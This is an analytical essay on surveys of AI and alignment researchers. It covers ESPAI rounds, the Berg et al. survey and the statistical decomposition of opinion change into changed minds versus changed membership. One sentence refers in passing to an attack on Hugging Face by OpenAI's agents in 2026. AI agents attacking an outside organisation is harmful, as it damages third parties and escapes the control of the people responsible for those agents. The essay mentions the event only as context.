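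There is little direct evidence on why people decline to take part. The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and a link let people explain why they didn't want to participate. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands did so. Two of them objected partly to the likely effects of such research, for instance that long-term risks draw attention away from other problems. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Even this could raise estimates of risk, since people who expect AI to become powerful soon have more reason to fear it.

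There is less reason to worry about dropouts in 2023 than in 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey. A bias that stays the same size cancels out in the difference between two years' averages, but a bias that changes between rounds looks like a change of opinion.

### A survey of the alignment community itself

Berg and colleagues had much less control over who answered their 2024 survey. They work at AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, and they recruited nearly all their 125 or so respondents through a post on LessWrong. Respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, or that current projects covered the plausible approaches well. Roughly two thirds supported a pause or slowdown in AI development.

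The on-track question measures difficulty more closely than p(doom) does because it resembles F, the chance that nobody has a workable method. But the answers also depend on how soon respondents expect AGI and on how the question is worded. The same respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they had expected their colleagues to be. Progress is an easier standard than a solution, so this result is compatible with the on-track one, but headlines about each would give different impressions of the community.

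Readers disagreed over whether the sample was typical. One had started the survey, found it long and its questions poorly phrased, and given up. He guessed that the people who finished were more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researchers" implies, and that many others would have been put off because a little-known for-profit company was running the survey. The surveyors replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. They added that the survey took about 15 minutes and earned $40 for charity, or $160 an hour.

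The reply shows that most respondents really worked on alignment, but not that they were a fair sample of those who do. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the post, so there is no response rate, and there is no comparison with non-respondents like ESPAI's. Berg and colleagues gave $3,720 on behalf of 93 eligible respondents, 63 of whom chose to support one of two training programmes, AI Safety Camp or MATS. That would fit a sample with many recent trainees, although respondents may simply have thought that those programmes would make the best use of the money.

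Respondents who named an employer included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, but nobody named MIRI or Google DeepMind. MIRI's staff had raised Bensinger's 2021 average by a lot, so if they didn't take part in 2024, putting his questions to that sample could have shown a large fall in pessimism for that reason alone.

The survey could still help fill the largest gap in the evidence, because Berg and colleagues published the anonymised answers. They also asked how long each person had been involved in alignment, and about 40% had been for two years or more. Anyone could compare this group's answers to the on-track question with those of newer people, to test directly whether entrants and incumbents differ. Berg and colleagues report that stricter inclusion criteria didn't significantly change their main results, but they don't give this comparison. With about 50 people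 in one group and 75 in the other, and a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale, the gap would have to exceed roughly a third of a point to be statistically significant.

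## What repeated surveys of AI researchers can and cannot show

Berg and colleagues surveyed alignment researchers only once, so their results can't show whether opinion is changing. ESPAI can, at least for AI researchers in general. AI Impacts has run it four times since 2016, and it includes a question about how hard a central alignment problem is. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that round's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. But different people answer each time, and in 2023 the organisers also invited a broader group, so that year's change in answers mixes changes in opinion with changes in who responded.

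### How hard researchers rate Russell's problem

After reading the summary of Russell's argument, ESPAI respondents say whether it points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is "compared to other problems in AI", on a five-point scale.

In 2023, 36% of respondents rated the alignment problem harder than other problems and 21% rated it much harder, while the other 43% thought it was no harder. Grace and colleagues report the same pattern for 2022, and say that respondents rated the problem as more important, urgent and difficult than 2016 respondents did. Their main text gives percentages only for 2023 and shows the earlier rounds on a chart. Perceived difficulty therefore seems to have risen between 2016 and 2022 and then changed little.

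The rise could be a composition effect. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in both 2016 and 2022, but the field grew rapidly in between. The number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 73% between 2019 and 2021 alone. Many of the 738 people who answered in 2022 had probably published nothing at these conferences by 2016. If younger researchers had learned to think of alignment as hard, their arrival would have raised the average even if no veteran had changed their mind.

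On a related question, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose over the same period, from 49% of 167 people in 2016 to 68% of 263 in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023. The first increase is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The second is well within sampling error.

The anonymised 2023 data would allow an easy test of the composition explanation. Most people with seven or more years in the field by 2023 were already there in 2016. If turnover explains the rise, these veterans should still rate the problem much as the 2016 respondents did, and newer researchers should rate it harder. If both groups give the same ratings, either the veterans changed their minds or their colleagues who thought the problem easy have left. Veterans' answers about extremely bad outcomes differ from other respondents' by only a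 few points, which is some reason to expect that they changed their minds about difficulty too.

Ratings of alignment's difficulty relative to other problems in AI can also change because those other problems come to seem easier or harder. This probably didn't cause the rise since 2016. Later respondents expected 15 of the 18 tasks forecast in 2016 to become feasible later than the 2016 group had predicted. Other problems in AI had, if anything, come to look harder, and people still rated alignment as harder relative to them than before.

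Between 2022 and 2023 the forecasts moved the other way, with 21 of 32 tasks expected sooner. If respondents' view of alignment itself had stayed the same, slightly more of them should have called it harder than other problems. Perhaps they came to think it a little easier, but the forecasts moved by only one year on average, and a five-point scale is probably too coarse to show the effect of such a small shift.

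Russell's argument also covers only part of alignment, since it describes a system that pursues a badly specified goal. Someone could share Hubinger's worry about training on long real-world tasks and still think Russell's problem is no harder than other problems in AI.

### The fall in extreme outcomes between 2022 and 2023

In one ESPAI question, respondents divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the mean probability for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

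The ten-point fall is too large to be explained by chance. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about 2.3 points. But the sample also changed. AI Impacts invited authors from only NeurIPS and ICML in 2022, then added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR in 2023, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778.

The mean might have fallen because authors at the four new venues were less worried. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the new venues with those from the original two and found similar opinions. This is convincing because the new venues could explain the drop only if their authors had given much lower answers. If authors from the original venues still averaged 14% in 2023 and made up half the sample, the other half would have had to average 4% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. If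 they had made up more than about 64% of the sample, the overall mean would have stayed above 9% even if everyone else had answered zero.

A smaller difference between venues could still explain part of the fall. If authors from the original venues had averaged 10% in 2023 and the others 8%, in equal numbers, adding the new venues would account for one point of the five-point fall. The remaining four points would be a fall among authors at the original two conferences, which could have several causes.

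Each survey round invites people who published in the previous year, so the invitation list changes even when the venues don't. The same arithmetic applies to this turnover as to new venues. If half the NeurIPS and ICML authors were new in 2023 and the rest still averaged 14%, the new ones would have had to average 4%. That is unlikely, because less experienced researchers tend to be slightly more worried than veterans. The sample also couldn't have included many people whom ChatGPT drew into AI, because the researchers invited in 2023 had published in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

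In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished the survey, against 95% in 2023. The question about long-run impact went to everyone, but 179 of the 738 people in 2022 didn't answer it. If they were less worried than those who did, the 2022 figures were too high. Missing answers can't explain the whole five-point fall in the mean, because the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% even if all 179 had answered zero. If they had averaged 7%, half the average of those who answered, the 2022 mean would have been 12.3%, and missing answers would account for 1.7 of the five points.

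Missing answers could have a larger effect on the share of people who gave at least 10%. Under the extreme assumption that none of the 179 people with missing answers would have done so, the 2022 share would have been 36%, below the 2023 figure. If they had been half as likely as the others to give at least 10%, the share would have been 42%, and about six points of the ten-point drop from 2022 to 2023 would disappear.

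The mean probability of an *extremely good* outcome also fell between the two rounds. A drop in worry alone wouldn't explain this, but a change in who finished the survey could. People who find both utopia and extinction far-fetched may have been more likely to abandon a long survey about advanced AI in 2022. If more of them finished in 2023, the mean probabilities of both extremes would have fallen. AI Impacts has also varied how much it pays respondents over the years, which may have affected who finished.

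Even when a survey repeats a question word for word, the questions asked before it can affect the answers. The 2023 round added questions about a range of risks, and in AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says that half of respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. Someone who has just thought about deepfakes may put more probability on "on balance bad" and less on the extremes. Since AI Impacts assigned these questions at random, comparing the two halves would show whether the questions affected the answers.

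Respondents may also have changed their minds. ChatGPT's release and two widely publicised letters about AI risk came between the rounds. Over the same period, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. An earlier date might be expected to increase worry, so a fall in expectations of extreme outcomes is a little surprising. Perhaps people who had used a capable chatbot for a year found it easier to imagine a future that was neither wonderful nor terrible, but nobody has tested this.

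These rough limits suggest that new venues and missing answers together explain at most about three of the five points. At least two would then come from researchers changing their minds, from turnover or from the new questions, and ESPAI's averages can't separate these causes. Even if researchers did change their minds about catastrophe, that wouldn't mean they thought alignment was easier, and their ratings of Russell's problem showed no such shift.

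### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 authors who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The table compares the main results with those from 2023.

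| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, general question: mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, general question: median | 5% | 10% |
| Gave at least 10%, all versions of the question | about 47% | 51% |
| 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
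| Want more priority for AI safety research | 70% | 72% |
| Would feel most optimistic with faster AI progress | 39% | 34% |
| Would feel most optimistic with much slower AI progress | 5% | 9% |

The median doubled from 5% to 10% because of a small change in the answers. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when the share answering 10% or more rises slightly past half. Grace and colleagues report that 41–51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance in 2023, depending on the version of the question. The average is about 47% when each version is weighted by its number of answers. In 2024 the share was 51%, an increase of four points that moved the median to 10%.

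A small change in who responded could have produced the same increase. Suppose 47% of the people invited still thought the risk was at least 10%, but 10.9% of that group answered in 2024, compared with 9.3% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be about 10%, and 51% of the respondents would put the risk at 10% or more. The response rate fell by a third between the two rounds, which makes this plausible, although no published evidence suggests that worried people were more likely to answer in 2024 than before.

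The new figures can't extend the series that fell from 14% to 9%. The 14% and 9% come from the question with five outcomes, while the new 18% comes from a direct question about extinction or disempowerment. In 2023, respondents gave a mean of 9% to the five-outcome question and 16.2% to the direct one. The format of the question changed the mean by more than seven points within a single round, more than the whole fall between 2022 and 2023.

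The direct question should have had the lower mean, because extinction is only one of the extremely bad outcomes and the question with five outcomes assumes that the machines exist, which the direct question doesn't. Its mean was higher, probably because people gave extinction more weight when it was the only outcome in front of them than when they had to divide 100% among five.

Surveys by different teams are even harder to compare. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome in a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, while ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That result is compatible with ESPAI's, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

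The venues stayed the same in 2024, but the mix of people who publish there may have changed. According to the 2024 report, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these conferences. If that trend continues, ESPAI will gradually lose a group that sees the newest systems first, and its averages could change even if the venue list does not. If academics are generally more sceptical about explosive growth than laboratory staff, as they were in the interviews by Field and colleagues, the loss would make AI researchers as a whole look more sceptical than they are.

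Portfolio doesn't report how the 2024 respondents rated the difficulty of Russell's problem. Its closest figures are for two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe, which 46% and 43% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. For the spread of false information, the figure was 83%, down from 86% in 2023. Concern about other everyday harms also fell slightly, so the rise in extinction estimates doesn't seem to be part of a general rise in worry about AI.

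The results came out amid the public alarm of autumn 2026, but respondents had answered 21 months earlier. Their answers therefore can't show how researchers reacted to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents or to anything else that happened in 2026.

### Why this is not a series of alignment researchers

Few ESPAI respondents work on alignment. The 2023 round went to people who had published in 2022, when about 1% of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were about safety. If alignment researchers made up 1% of respondents and all lowered their estimates by 20 points, the overall mean would have dropped by 0.2 points. Even if they made up 10.3%, AI Impacts' rough upper bound, the mean would have dropped by only two points. ESPAI could therefore miss a change of opinion among all alignment researchers, and a change in its average is almost no evidence about their views.

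ESPAI also never invites alignment researchers who publish nothing at the six venues. Its respondents judge the difficulty of alignment from a short summary of one argument, so their answers are better evidence of how the problem looks to other AI researchers than to those who work on it.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable series of surveys of alignment researchers. Bensinger's survey of 2021, Berg and colleagues' of 2024 and CaML's polls of 2026 are separate snapshots. So is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports 17 interviews with safety experts about the field's overall strategy and deliberately leaves out the details of technical concepts. No two of these used the same question about difficulty with similar groups. A trend line drawn through them from 2021 to 2026 would mix together the effects of changes in the question, the recruitment and the membership of the field.

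Individual estimates in the news are an even weaker guide. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the interviews, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade recruited the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented and that mostly people with something to say agreed to talk. Alarming interviews like these could appear even if average opinion in the laboratories hadn't changed.

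ESPAI could begin to fill the gap by asking respondents whether they work on alignment, but the group would be small. If 3% of the 2024 respondents had said yes, that would have been 47 people. If their estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the means of two groups of that size in different rounds would have to differ by about ten points before we could be confident that the change wasn't due to chance.

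## Splitting a change into changed minds and changed members

A survey that questions different people each time can still help explain why the average changed if it records a few facts about each respondent, such as where they work and when they started working on alignment. Researchers can then estimate how much of the change came from opinions shifting within groups and how much came from groups changing size. Demographers have used this kind of calculation for decades to study changes in death rates.

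### Kitagawa's formula

In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to compare the death rates of two populations that differ in age, sex and race. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. If s is a group's share of respondents, m is its mean answer, A is the overall mean, and 1 and 2 mark the two surveys, it reads:

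A₂ − A₁ = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2 + Σ (m₂ − m₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

Σ means adding up the terms over all groups. The first sum measures changed membership, because it multiplies each group's change in share by its average answer over the two surveys. The second measures changed minds, because it multiplies each group's change in opinion by its average share. Kitagawa wrote about rates, but the arithmetic works for any overall mean built from group means.

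In the earlier versions of the invented survey, every group either kept its answer or raised it by the same amount. Suppose instead that incumbents go from 60% to 70%, laboratory staff go from 35% to 40%, and academic entrants stay at 20%.

| Group | Share of respondents | Answer | Changed membership | Changed minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbents | 60% → 20% | 60 → 70 | −0.40 × 65 = −26 | 10 × 0.40 = 4 |
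| Laboratory staff | 30% → 35% | 35 → 40 | 0.05 × 37.5 = 1.875 | 5 × 0.325 = 1.625 |
| Academic entrants | 10% → 45% | 20 → 20 | 0.35 × 20 = 7 | 0 |
| Everyone | | 48.5 → 37 | **−17.125** | **+5.625** |

The mean fell by 11.5 points. Changed membership took off about 17 points, and changed minds put back between five and six.

Academics have +7 in the membership column, although their arrival is a large part of why the mean fell, because any group that gains share adds more of its answers to the sum. Subtracting the same number from every group's average answer before multiplying by its change in share makes the rows comparable. The midpoint of the two overall means, 42.75, is a sensible choice. The column total doesn't change, since the gains and losses in share cancel out, but the rows become about −8.9 for incumbents, −0.3 for laboratory staff and −8.0 for academics. The incumbents' shrinking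 share and the academics' growing share therefore explain nearly all of the effect, in roughly equal parts.

Economists usually know a later version of the method, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. It splits a wage gap between two groups, such as men and women, into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in how employers reward those characteristics. It uses regression, which can handle many background variables at once, including continuous ones such as years of experience. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method.

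Kitagawa's version has a practical advantage for a small field because it needs only the size and mean of each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that a researcher could publish those figures without disclosing anyone's individual answers. If a surveyor published them in a small table each round, outsiders could do the whole calculation.

### Why the split depends on the choice of shares

Kitagawa's formula uses average shares, but it is just as legitimate to use the shares from either survey. The results differ a good deal:

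| Shares used for changed minds | Changed minds | Changed membership | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | +7.5 | −19 | −11.5 |
| Year 2 | +3.75 | −15.25 | −11.5 |
| Average of the two | +5.625 | −17.125 | −11.5 |

The difference arises because the incumbents changed their minds the most and also lost the most share. Their ten-point rise adds six points to the average when they are 60% of respondents but only two when they are 20%. Kitagawa also developed a three-part version that shows this overlap separately. The change in membership alone, with answers kept at Year 1 levels, lowers the average by 15.25 points, and the change in opinion alone, with shares kept at Year 1 levels, raises it by 7.5. The remaining −3.75 points are the interaction, which exists only because membership and opinion changed at once. Using average shares assigns half of the interaction to each.

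The row using Year 1 shares shows how far the average would have moved if the community had kept its original make-up, so it is the natural choice for seeing how the evidence affected the views of people already working on the problem. The row using Year 2 shares shows how far opinion has moved in a community with today's make-up. Average shares are a reasonable compromise when nobody has a particular question in mind, but it seems better to publish the Year 1 and Year 2 results as well.

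In this example every choice gives the same sign, but the signs can differ when groups move in opposite directions. If incumbents had risen by ten points, academics had fallen by ten and laboratory staff had stayed put, changed minds would contribute +5 points with Year 1 shares and −2.5 with Year 2 shares. No single figure could then describe the change of opinion, so a surveyor should report the groups separately.

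More frequent surveys shrink the problem, because the interaction is a product of two changes and both are small over a short interval. If the shifts in the example had happened evenly over three years and the survey had run every year, the yearly figures for changed minds would add up to 6.25 points with each interval's starting shares and to 5 with its closing shares, instead of 7.5 and 3.75. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas-Romo) shrinks the interval to zero and gives a formula for a population average that changes continuously.

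### Following cohorts by year of entry

Groups such as "laboratory staff" are hard to follow over time because people keep joining and leaving. Sociologists who study public opinion often group people by something fixed, usually year of birth, and call each group a cohort. Cohort replacement, in which older cohorts die and younger ones reach adulthood, can shift a country's opinions even if no adult changes their mind.

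James Davis used it to study American opinion in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, which covers 42 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey that draws a fresh sample each time. He grouped respondents into five-year age bands and the surveys into periods about five years apart, so that people aged 20–24 in one period are 25–29 in the next. In the early 1970s, for example, 72% of the youngest band said they would let a communist speak in public. Five years later, 68% of the same cohort said so. The respondents were different but came from the same population, so the four-point drop estimates how far that cohort's opinion moved.

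The answers became about three percentage points more liberal over the 15 years. Davis found that this small trend combined two different processes. Opinion within cohorts, which he called the weather, turned conservative in the late 1970s and recovered in the 1980s. Cohort replacement, which he called the climate, gradually pushed almost every question in a liberal direction. In Davis's earlier comparison, *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, tolerant answers rose by about 23 points between 1954 and 1972–73. About five of those points came from cohort replacement itself and four from the longer schooling of younger cohorts, which leaves more than half to other causes.

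Replacement matters most when individuals rarely change their views. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* tested how settled people are on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. A model of settled dispositions fitted the answers somewhat better than one in which people keep updating. But the answers came from the general public, and researchers who revise a forecast after every new AI model may be much less settled.

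For the alignment community, the obvious fixed characteristic is the year in which someone took up the subject. Here is an invented pair of surveys, again with the percentage chance that alignment fails:

| Took up alignment | 2023: share | 2023: mean | 2026: share | 2026: mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2020 | 50% | 45 | 25% | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 50% | 30 | 25% | 34 |
| 2024–2026 | – | – | 50% | 20 |
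| Everyone | | 37.5 | | 30.25 |

Kitagawa's formula doesn't work for the third row, because people who had not yet joined have no 2023 mean, but a simpler calculation does. The combined mean of the two older cohorts rose from 37.5 to 40.5, so changed minds contributed +3. The newcomers are half of the 2026 respondents and average 20.5 points lower than the older cohorts, so replacement contributed −10.25. The two parts add up to the observed fall of 7.25.

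With more than two surveys, a regression can also split the change. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed fitting the answer as a linear function of survey date and cohort, which here is the respondent's year of entry. Suppose that in the fit, answers rise by one point with each survey year and are two points lower for each later year of entry. If the average year of entry moves from 2018 to 2022 while the surveys move from 2023 to 2026, changed minds account for 3 × 1 = +3 points and replacement accounts for 4 × (−2) = −8 points.

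Davis could treat losses from birth cohorts as minor among Americans under 80, but alignment researchers often leave the field, and not at random. If a cohort's optimists are the most likely to quit, the cohort will look more worried in the next survey even if nobody in it has changed their mind. The "changed minds" part of any cohort calculation therefore also includes the effect of selective departures.

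Wide cohorts cause a further error. Davis reports Firebaugh's objection that five-year bands leave a lot of variation inside each band, and replies that finer bands would have made little difference in his data. The objection is stronger in a field that may double in three years. A band labelled "joined since 2020" would consist mostly of people who joined early in that period in one survey, and mostly of more recent arrivals in the next. Asking for the exact year of joining is just as easy and lets the analyst choose the bands later.

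### Three clocks that run together

Cohort tables can't show why a cohort's average estimate changed. Time in the field always equals the survey date minus the entry date, so any two of these determine the third.

Suppose every cohort's mean estimate rises by one percentage point a year, and each year's newcomers start at 20%. One explanation is that each year spent in the field makes people one point more worried. Another is that events make everyone one point more worried each year, while each new cohort is by nature one point more optimistic than the last. Both explanations give the same mean for every cohort in every year, so surveying more people would not show which is right.

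If views depend on time in the field, today's newcomers will in ten years hold the views of today's ten-year veterans. If views depend on events and the alarming events stop, the newcomers' estimates will stay as far below the veterans' as they are now. The third premise of the composition argument, that differences survive entry, therefore depends on which explanation is right, and arithmetic on repeated cross-sections isn't enough to determine that.

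Willard Rodgers raised the same objection to cohort studies in general. Davis accepts that "no statistical hocus pocus" can solve the problem, but he argues that a cohort table still separates conversion (people in a cohort changing their opinions) from replacement, which is enough for the basic question here. To learn why a cohort converted, he recommends measuring the suspected cause directly. In alignment, that might mean asking whether people had read a particular evaluation report or worked under an experienced researcher.

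A sudden jump across all cohorts is easier to interpret than a steady trend. If every cohort jumped by ten points between two surveys after years of barely moving, some event would be a much better explanation than experience, because time in the field grows at a constant rate. Cohorts can react alike to events, at least among the public. Davis ran 123 tests of whether cohorts moved at different rates, and only one clearly showed that they did. Cohorts in the alignment community may not react alike, since the people in the Harvard audience who had known less about the arguments raised their estimates most.

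### Reweighting to a fixed population

An analyst can instead remove the effect of changed membership from the average by reweighting, or counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches a chosen population. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of that population divided by the group's share of the sample.

In the three-group example, the Year 2 respondents match the make-up of Year 1 if each incumbent gets a weight of 0.60/0.20, or 3, each laboratory staff member about 0.86, and each academic about 0.22. The reweighted Year 2 mean is 56, which is 7.5 points above the Year 1 mean of 48.5. That difference equals the figure for changed minds with Year 1 shares, because the two methods are the same arithmetic in a different order. Reweighting is more convenient when there are many background variables or when the analyst wants a median or a whole distribution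 as well as a mean.

The target is a choice about what the average is supposed to describe, and statistics can't make it. At least four targets are defensible for alignment:

- **The first round's respondents**, which keeps the series comparable but ties it to whoever happened to answer that year.
- **The latest round's respondents**, which shows how a group like today's would have answered earlier, provided that the first round included enough people of each kind.
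- **Everyone whom the surveyor invited**, which corrects for known differences between people who answer and people who don't.
- **An outside count of the field**, such as the 2025 list of technical safety staff, which is the only one of the four that aims at the community itself.

The outside count is the most attractive target but the least reliable, because the staff numbers on that list are guesses. Depending on how fast Anthropic's team grew, the laboratories have 15% or 25% of the staff. If laboratory staff gave answers 10 points below everyone else's, that uncertainty would move the reweighted mean by only one point. Whether to count conference authors matters far more. An analyst should use the same target for every round, because changing it between rounds brings the composition effect back.

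Weighting also reduces precision. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 400 people in Year 2, this gives about 192, so the reweighted average is about as precise as one from 192 equally weighted people. Weighting also can't make up for groups missing from the sample. Nobody in the 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues named MIRI as an employer, so that sample can't represent a community that includes MIRI.

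### What reweighting did to a survey of economists

A recent survey shows how much this matters in practice. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, strong forecasters and the public for predictions about the American economy. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted in the first three groups, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, which took eight hours on average.

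The 69 economists in the final sample were younger and more European than those invited. Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience, against 57% of the invitation list, and 35% were based in North America, against 55%. Karger and colleagues therefore weighted the sample to match the list on experience and continent. They had an AI agent and human assistants look up public information about everyone invited, including people who never replied. They then set the weights by raking, which adjusts them to match one variable, then the next, and repeats until the sample matches on all of them. The largest weight was about 13 times the smallest.

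The median forecasts moved like this:

| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | Unweighted | Reweighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual GDP growth, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth if AI progress is rapid | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, all things considered | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force if AI progress is rapid | 58.0% | 55.0% |

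Reweighting made the growth forecasts more conservative and the labour forecasts more dramatic, so even the direction of the correction would have been hard to predict. Karger and colleagues call the overall effect minimal and note that all the shifts lie well within the forecasters' ranges of uncertainty.

That comparison makes the unweighted figures look more reliable than they are. A forecaster's range shows how unsure they are about the future, not how accurately a sample of 69 people represents economists' opinions. The labour-force share was 62.6% in 2025, so the unweighted median implies a fall of 4.6 points in the rapid scenario and the reweighted median a fall of 7.6. Reweighting increases the expected fall by about two thirds, and the study's summary reports the reweighted figure, 55%. Anyone who compared an unweighted first wave with a reweighted second one could mistake a three-point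 difference caused by reweighting for a change of opinion.

Karger and colleagues didn't reweight the other expert groups because they were too small, and they tell readers to treat those results as describing only the people recruited. An alignment survey can expect groups of about the same size as their 27 industry staff and 25 policy researchers. Even the economist sample was too small to match on every characteristic. Well-known economists were 11% of the invitation list but only two of the 69 respondents, so weighting on fame would have made each of those two count for more than 5% of the result.

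Reweighting also assumes that the few economists who gave up eight hours think like the many others with the same experience and continent who didn't. As with ESPAI, public career records can't show whether this is true.

### Where these methods fail

**The survey didn't record the variable that mattered.** Any composition effect from that variable is then counted as changed minds. A survey doesn't need to record everything, though. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* warns that a characteristic can strongly predict an outcome and still explain little of its change over time, if the mix of people hardly changed. For example, if two groups' average estimates of alignment difficulty differ by 30 points, the mean moves by only 0.6 points when the groups' shares of the sample shift by two percentage points. A five-point gap moves it by two points when the shares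 shift by 40. Adding variables also doesn't steadily explain more of a change, because one variable's effect can cancel another's. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in an earlier version of their paper, quote Kitagawa's caution that a difference between two rates is unlike the total variance in a regression, of which added variables explain more and more.

**The groups are too small.** Suppose that answers within each group of the invented survey had a standard deviation of 25 points. Only ten academics answered in Year 1, so their mean would have a standard error of about eight points. With Year 1 shares, which give academics little weight, the estimated effect of changed minds would be 7.5 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is probably a real rise. With Year 2 shares, which give academics 45% of the weight, it would be 3.75 points with a standard error of 4.1, which could easily reflect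 no real change. The choice of shares therefore affects the estimate's precision as well as its size.

**The groups are too broad.** Merging small groups reduces random error but adds systematic error. If the surveyor combined laboratory staff and academics into "newer members", their mean would fall from 31.25 to 28.75, even though laboratory staff had become more worried and academics hadn't moved. Kitagawa's formula would then give +2.5 for changed minds instead of +5.625, missing more than half the rise in opinion. Karger and colleagues found that the groups they surveyed differed little compared with the disagreement inside each group, so job categories may miss most of what shapes people's views.

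**People change groups.** This failure is the easiest to miss, because the two parts still add up to the total change. In the earlier example of 100 machine-learning researchers who moved into alignment, no one changed their mind and the pooled average stayed the same. Yet Kitagawa's formula with average shares gives a three-point fall from changed minds and a three-point rise from changed membership. Grouping people by characteristics they can't change, such as the year they took up alignment or the work they did before, avoids the problem.

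**The background variable has a curved effect.** Analysts who enter years in the field as a number in a regression usually fit a straight line. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-Attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* criticises the standard method for assuming this linear relationship. If newcomers' estimates rise quickly for two years and then level off, a straight line fits them badly, and some of the error is counted as changed minds. Grouping people into bands of years avoids the assumption but brings back the problem of small groups.

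**The headline figure is a median.** Reweighting works for medians, but the change can't be split neatly by group. In the three-group example, the median falls from 60 to 40. With Year 2 opinions and Year 1 membership it would be 70, so changed minds raise it by 10 and changed membership lowers it by 30. In the other order, changed membership lowers the median to 35, and changed minds then raise it by 5. *Explaining Disparities at Quantiles* (Baum and Zhou, 2023) extends the Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder method to quantiles such as the median, but a sample of a hundred is small for that kind of extension.

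A simpler remedy is to split the change in the share of respondents whose answer is at or above a fixed threshold, such as a 10% chance of failure. A share is the mean of yes-or-no answers, so Kitagawa's formula applies to it exactly, and one very high answer can't distort it. It also avoids jumps like the doubling of ESPAI's median in 2024. That jump reflected a four-point rise in the share, which an analyst could sensibly divide between changed minds and changed members.

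### What a survey should ask

Most of these failures can't be repaired after the survey closes, but a handful of questions would prevent many of them. A survey of the alignment community that wanted later readers to be able to split its changes should ask at least the following:

1. What is the chance that nobody will have a workable alignment method when someone first builds AI systems more capable than people? The wording and the place in the questionnaire should stay the same in every round, and any question about catastrophe should come afterwards.
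2. In what year did you first spend a substantial part of your working time on alignment?
3. What were you doing just before that: studying, academic machine learning, industrial machine learning, or something else?
4. Where do you work now, and is your main work technical safety research, other AI development, or policy?
5. Roughly what share of your working time goes to alignment today?
6. Did you answer the previous round?

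The second and third answers should never change, so they sort people into fixed groups. The fourth shows where people have moved, and the fifth lets an analyst define the community more narrowly or broadly without a new survey. The sixth identifies people whose current answers could be compared with their earlier ones.

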